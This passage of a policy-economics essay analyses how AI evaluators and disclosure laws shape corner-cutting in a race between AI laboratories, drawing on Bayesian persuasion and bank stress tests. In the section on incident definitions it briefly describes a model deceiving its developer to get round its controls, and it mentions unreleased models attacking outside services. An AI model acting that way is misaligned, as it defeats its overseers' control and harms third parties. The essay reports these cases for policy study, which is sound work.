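| Private alerts | 40% | 0% |

If one reckless laboratory is enough to cause a disaster, public alerts are better, because they confine corner-cutting to as few cases as possible. Private alerts are better if at least one laboratory must always have a carefully built system, for example to defend against the other laboratory's system.

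Private alerts also do more damage if they leak. If each laboratory finds out whenever the other receives one, both will cut corners 40% of the time, twice as often as with public alerts. Leaks are more likely when more people receive the results. According to the UK government, AISI uses its findings in its work with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

So far, neither laboratory has cared what the other does. Now suppose that cutting corners brings a laboratory an extra 0.2 if the other does so too. A laboratory that receives no private alert must now consider that the other may have received one and be cutting corners. To keep the unalerted laboratory careful, the evaluator has to alert each laboratory 25% of the time instead of 20%, so at least one of them cuts corners half the time.

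Public alerts have a different problem, because two outcomes are possible when there is no alert. Both laboratories are willing to be careful if each expects the other to be, but if each expects the other to cut corners, each gains 0.2 by cutting corners too. Lagziel and colleagues stress that an outside informer cannot control which equilibrium follows its announcement. A cautious evaluator would therefore issue alerts often enough that the absence of one lowers the belief in "close" to 0.4. Each laboratory would then stay careful even if it expected the other not to, but corner-cutting would happen 33% of the time instead of 20%.

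### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators face a similar choice when they decide how much of a stress test's results to publish. A stress test estimates whether each bank could survive a severe downturn. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk (the Hirshleifer effect), but that banks may be unable to share risk at all without some disclosure.

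An example much simpler than their model shows why. Ten banks each need 100 in cash to be sure of surviving, and can get it only by selling risky assets to investors. The assets are worth 120 on average at a strong bank and 60 at a weak one. Investors know how many banks are strong, but only the regulator knows which ones.

In normal times, eight banks are strong. If the regulator says nothing, investors will pay the average value of 108 to any bank, and all ten survive. If it publishes everything, the two weak banks can raise only 60 each. In bad times, only four banks are strong and the average value is 84, so no bank can raise enough unless the regulator reveals something. If it publishes everything, only the four strong banks are safe. If it instead gives a passing grade to the four strong banks and two of the weak ones, the assets of those six are worth exactly 100 on average, and all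 six are safe.

| Banks sure of surviving | Silence | Full disclosure | Best passing grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times (8 strong) | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Bad times (4 strong) | 0 | 4 | 6 |

In an earlier version of their paper, Goldstein and Leitner found the same pattern in their full model, with no disclosure best in normal times and partial disclosure best in bad times. The published version gives conditions under which a single cutoff between passing and failing is enough. In other cases, the best rule has several cutoffs or doesn't follow the order of the banks' strength.

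These theoretical results don't measure how much risk-sharing real stress tests have preserved or destroyed. Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* reports that Goldstein and the accounting scholar Haresh Sapra advise regulators to be careful about how much they disclose about individual banks. Full disclosure could make the banking system more stable but harm some of those banks. The US Congress required the Federal Reserve to publish its stress test results but let regulators decide how much detail to give.

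The comparison with AI has limits. A passing grade saves a weak bank because investors pay the same price for all banks that pass. Laboratories don't pool their risks in this way, and in the race example vagueness helps only by changing how they behave.

### Whether an evaluator can keep its promise

The evaluator in the example would break its own rule if it could do so unnoticed. When it finds that the race is close, the rule requires an alert one time in three, but the alert makes the laboratory cut corners. A laboratory that expected the evaluator to skip these alerts would learn nothing from the absence of one, so it would keep its belief of 0.6 and always cut corners.

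Suppose instead that the evaluator can't commit to a rule but can prove what it found, and the laboratory knows this. The result is unravelling, as with the firm that could prove demand was weak. The laboratory would learn the truth even if the evaluator said nothing, and corner-cutting would return to 60%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest avoiding this problem by limiting what the sender learns. They show that a sender who publicly chooses a test, and can then hide but not falsify its result, does as well as one who must publish everything. An evaluator could therefore choose a test that shows only whether the gap is under 2 months. The evaluator would then have no finer result to hide or prove, and corner-cutting would stay at 20%.

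An evaluator might still run further tests in private and publish only the convenient ones. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who must publish a first test but can do this afterwards. They call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by revealing the truth to a receiver who holds it. They prove that, in settings like the race example, the sender can still achieve the full-commitment result if every belief the best test produces is credible.

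The beliefs in the race example pass this check. Without an alert, the laboratory is already careful, so the evaluator has nothing to gain from more evidence. After an alert, the laboratory knows that the race is close, so no honest test can change that belief.

The check fails if there are degrees of care. Dai and colleagues give an example with three actions, restated here as no precautions, some precautions and full precautions. The laboratory takes some precautions if it thinks the chance that the race is far apart is between one third and two thirds, and full precautions if the chance is higher. When the chance is in the middle range, the evaluator would like to run another test and publish the result only if it showed that the race was far apart. A laboratory that suspected this would treat the lack of a second result as a sign that the race was not far apart. The evaluator then does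 worse than under full commitment if the laboratory is unsure enough about how many extra tests the evaluator can run. If the laboratory knows the exact number, the evaluator can reassure it by running that many uninformative tests and publishing them all.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It describes an equilibrium in which the sender gets the full-commitment result because the receiver responds to any unexpected disclosure with an action that punishes the sender. This requires the receiver, after a surprise, to hold beliefs that happen to justify the punishment. Dai and colleagues rule out beliefs that contradict the published evidence, which seems more realistic for laboratories that can read a test report.

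Legal duties to disclose don't guarantee disclosure either. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to US regulators in 2018 and 2019. Only 41% reported within the one-year limit.

One official AI evaluator, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has made a limited commitment. It states that it chose its set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. On a public science test, the model scored 90%, against 96% for the best American model in the comparison. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%.

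That commitment prevents an evaluator from picking tests that make a race look close or lopsided. Outsiders can check it by comparing the announced list of tests with the published scores. A promise to hold back some findings, such as a one-in-three rule, is harder to check because outsiders would need to see the evaluator's confidential findings over many cases.

### Laboratories with their own sources

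Laboratories also learn about each other from released models, staff who change jobs, and rumours like the one that prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. Even a poor source can undo the evaluator's rule, because a laboratory that receives no alert is exactly indifferent between being careful and cutting corners.

Suppose a laboratory has its own estimate of whether the race is close, which is right 70% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the evaluator's choices. When there is no alert, this estimate moves the laboratory's belief that the race is close from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, so it cuts corners half the time. Total corner-cutting rises from 20% to 60%. That is worse than the 54% that would result if the evaluator never announced anything and the laboratory relied on its own estimate.

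The evaluator can do better by taking the laboratory's own source of information into account. If it issues alerts five times in seven when the race is close, the absence of an alert lowers the laboratory's estimated probability of a close race to 0.3, and its own information can raise this only to 0.5. The laboratory then cuts corners 43% of the time. Bergemann and Morris proved a general version of this point. As Lagziel and colleagues describe it, the better informed the players already are, the fewer Bayes correlated equilibria a designer can choose from.

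The same fragility appears when laboratories don't know the evaluator's rule. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers receivers who must infer the rule from experience. In simulations on randomly generated problems with four states and four actions, rules designed for receivers who know them performed poorly because they left beliefs on the boundary between two decisions. Rules designed for imperfectly rational receivers did better.

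*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) separates three departures from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model that are easy to confuse. The designer may be uncertain, the receiver may not know the rule, and the designer may not be bound to follow it. An AI evaluator would probably face all three. If it assumed that a laboratory would stay careful at a belief of 0.5, when the real limit was 0.45, its rule would lead the laboratory to always cut corners.

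The evaluator may not know the true state either. Ezell and Bucknall point out in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that AI companies often control how evidence about risk is produced and shared, and may have reasons to conceal or distort it. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries.

Companies may also behave differently once they know how an evaluator will use its results. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats AI evaluation as a way to monitor hidden behaviour and shows that using the results can change that behaviour. For instance, a laboratory might withhold its best system from the evaluator if it expected an alert to spur its rival. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes another kind of feedback in its simulation of developers, an evaluator, customers, a regulator,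 funders and the media. In each monthly round, developers plan their next steps using the previous round's public results.

### Who chooses the purpose of the rule

The evaluator in the example wants laboratories to be careful, but the same mathematics works for a government that wants them to race. If the prior probability that the race is close is 0.3 and the government reveals nothing, laboratories don't cut corners. The government could instead issue an alert every time the race was close and almost three times in seven when it wasn't. Laboratories would then cut corners nearly 60% of the time, just as the judge convicted 60% of defendants.

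Official evaluators have other objectives. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the centre as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. These objectives are no reason to think CAISI's DeepSeek results are wrong, and choosing the tests in advance makes the results more trustworthy. But a Chinese developer has some reason to wonder which comparisons CAISI would publish.

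The sender could also be an AI system. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) models an AI that knows the state and chooses what to signal to a human user, whose interests may differ from its own. The paper examines how much the user can still gain if the AI picks the signaling rule that best serves its own interests. In the one-laboratory example, the receiver gains nothing, since it earns 0.2 with or without the evaluator's alerts.

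A public body's deliberate vagueness also affects people outside the laboratories. Under the best rule, when the race is close, the body tells the public so only a third of the time. Legislators, insurers and customers might make better decisions if they always knew whether the race was close. The calculation leaves out these effects because it counts only corner-cutting.

Secrecy can also undermine trust in the evaluator. A commentary by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that when the White House evaluates AI models in secret, people may suspect the evaluators of favouritism or of overlooking serious flaws. It accepts that some details should stay classified because they could help people carry out cyberattacks.

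Vagueness is easier to defend if the evaluator publishes its rule and never makes a false statement. An agency that promises to report only gaps of under 2 months deceives nobody by staying silent about a gap of 4 months, but one that calls the race "unclear" when it knows the answer misleads anyone who takes the word in its ordinary sense. Keeping the rule secret is harder to justify even on strategic grounds, because laboratories stay careful without an alert only if they know how often the evaluator would have issued one.

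## What AI disclosure laws reveal, and to whom

A disclosure law fixes in advance what AI developers must reveal and to whom, as a rule published by an evaluator might. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the most advanced models, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. Under all of them, some of the information goes to the public and the rest goes to officials who must keep it confidential.

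California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same thresholds. So does Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

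In Europe, the duties cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the law.

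| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Unredacted to the EU's AI Office; public summary if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Risk tests at release | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary | Full results to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
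| Incidents | State office, 15 days | State office, 72 hours | State agency and attorney general, 72 hours | AI Office, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Risks from internal use | State office, normally every 3 months | State office, normally every 3 months | State agency, normally every 3 months | No separate regular report; the release report covers how the developer uses the model |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but outside evaluators get access to released models |
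| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same, except that the auditor sees everything relevant | Public: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards. AI Office: only what national security law requires |

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording differs slightly, as New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. In all three states, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury.

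### How much the officials and auditors see

A state office learns fairly little from an incident report, which covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The AI Office receives much more. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must normally hand over every test result relevant to the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It must also describe how it plans to improve the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ in capability. In its safety framework, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached.

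An official who read several developers' forecasts would have a good idea of how close the race was. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

Illinois relies on auditors instead. Its law is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and without taking notes. The state gets only a redacted copy of the audit report, so an auditor hired by the developer sees more than the regulator does. The audit determines whether the developer followed its own framework and met its publication duties, not whether its models are safe.

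### What a rival could learn

None of the race models describes these laws directly, so applying the models to them is a matter of inference.

The public documents reveal little about relative capability. A state transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, and by then rivals can usually test it themselves. The report matters more when access is restricted, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview. Under the state laws, giving a model to outside companies counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

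Only officials learn about risks from stronger AI systems that a developer uses internally. In the one-shot race models, hiding these systems helps if the developers are close together, because a rival that knew about them would cut corners. But where firms can adjust their speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding them does harm, because rivals can't tell whether a developer is racing ahead in private. A quarterly summary that only a state office reads doesn't help rivals find out sooner.

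Restraint is just as hard for rivals to see. A developer that holds a model back because it is dangerous publishes no transparency report on it and sends the AI Office no release report. Rivals that would slow down if others did therefore can't tell from the public filings that anyone has.

A developer that promises to slow down could make the promise easier to check by writing it into its safety framework. All three states can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and Illinois auditors will check compliance every year from 2028. But rivals might not hear of a breach until more than a year after it began. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The threat of fines also gives developers a reason to promise less.

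Frameworks mostly reveal safety methods, such as which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what precautions it takes when it finds them. Rivals that copy good methods become safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety also makes it easier for firms to hold back. But revealing details of safeguards can do harm because attackers can use them.

One way to tell safety information from information about the race is to ask whether it would still be useful without the developer's name. Details of a software flaw or a better test would be, but news of a lead is much less useful to a rival that doesn't know who is ahead. All three states will produce yearly reports that combine and anonymise information about incidents, which fits this distinction well. With so few developers, though, removing names hides little. If there are five developers and a report mentions one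 incident, each of the four that weren't involved can rule itself out, leaving four candidates. Anonymous news can also show that something is possible, as the rumour about the Millennium Prize problems did.

Even a redaction can inform rivals, because the states require developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Suppose one developer in five has found a dangerous hacking capability, and every developer that has found it redacts its results on cyberattacks. If a tenth of the other developers do the same, a redaction raises a rival's estimate of the chance that the developer has found the capability from 20% to 71%. If half of them do, the estimate rises only to 33%. Routine redactions therefore conceal more from rivals, but they also leave the public with less to read.

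### When warnings are compulsory

In Ding's example, advanced laboratories often keep quiet about dangers they have found, which makes a voluntary warning a weaker sign of progress. If a law forced every laboratory with proof of danger to publish it, a warning would become a stronger sign of progress. The rival would then accelerate after every warning, and accident risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points compared with no warnings at all. If the law instead required confidential reports to defenders, the risk would fall by 0.4 points.

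That benefit depends on the reports reaching people who can fix the problem. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't require them to tell the companies that maintain vulnerable software.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues proposed a system that includes this missing step. Anyone who found evidence of a dual-use capability, meaning one that can serve both attack and defence, would report it to a coordinator, who would pass important reports to defenders. Reporting could be voluntary or mandatory. The aim was to give government, developers and others as much time as possible to respond.

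The state laws have since created official channels for reports, but they define a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly. Someone must have been hurt after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk must have caused harm. A catastrophic risk is one that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other incident that qualifies is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Learning that a model can find thousands of software flaws doesn't meet this definition. The developer would only have to mention that capability in its risk summaries, which may come months later.

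The unreleased OpenAI models that attacked outside services in July 2026 might not have met the definition either, unless they had deceived OpenAI in this way. The EU Code probably covers such an attack, because it gives developers five days to report their models' involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach.

Project Glasswing did some of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator to do, by giving defenders early access to a model that could find flaws in their software. But Anthropic ran the project, chose the participants and announced the capability publicly at the same time.

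### The case for telling the public

Race models assume that only rivals see what a developer discloses, so they omit most of the reasons for publishing anything. All three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Outsiders can help enforce that rule only if they have published claims to compare with what they observe. The EU Code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

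Public warnings also reach defenders that no confidential scheme would include, such as a small hospital running outdated software.

Public disclosure also matters for consent. Most of the people an AI accident could harm neither own nor work for a developer, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore them. Voters can't demand a limit on a risk that only a regulator knows about. If they learn of it, they may press for penalties that make cutting corners less profitable. Those penalties could make even a close race safer, but the race models don't capture this effect because they hold the rewards for winning fixed.

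### The case for confidential reports, and their weaknesses

California's legislature exempted these reports from public-records law, reasoning that publishing them might endanger people or make an incident harder to handle. Developers would probably also write less candid forecasts for the AI Office if they expected competitors to read them.

A report is more likely to leak when several offices hold it. If each of four recipients had an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19%. Before passing a report on, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while officials in New York "may consider" them.

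A regulator that works in private may also grow too close to the companies it oversees, and outsiders would find this hard to notice. New York will charge large developers to fund the new office that supervises them. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their auditors. The law forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again.

Officials may also be unable to check what developers tell them. Developers write the summaries that the state offices receive, and they don't have to attach the underlying results. The AI Office can ask for more samples from a developer's tests, but it needs experts to examine them. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting urged the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They warned that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments in AI.

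Whistleblower protections partly make up for this. California bars developers from punishing an employee responsible for handling serious incidents who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. Such an employee can contradict a misleading summary without revealing the company's plans to its rivals.

### Whether disclosure has changed what rivals do

These laws have had little time to affect competition. New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect, and California's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027. The best-documented reaction to news of a competitor's progress is still OpenAI's work on the Millennium Prize problems, which followed a rumour rather than a legally required disclosure.

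The effect of the public documents will be hard to measure even with more time. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so their rivals may have learned little from the disclosures the law requires. Any effect should be easier to see when a developer that had published almost nothing has to start publishing.
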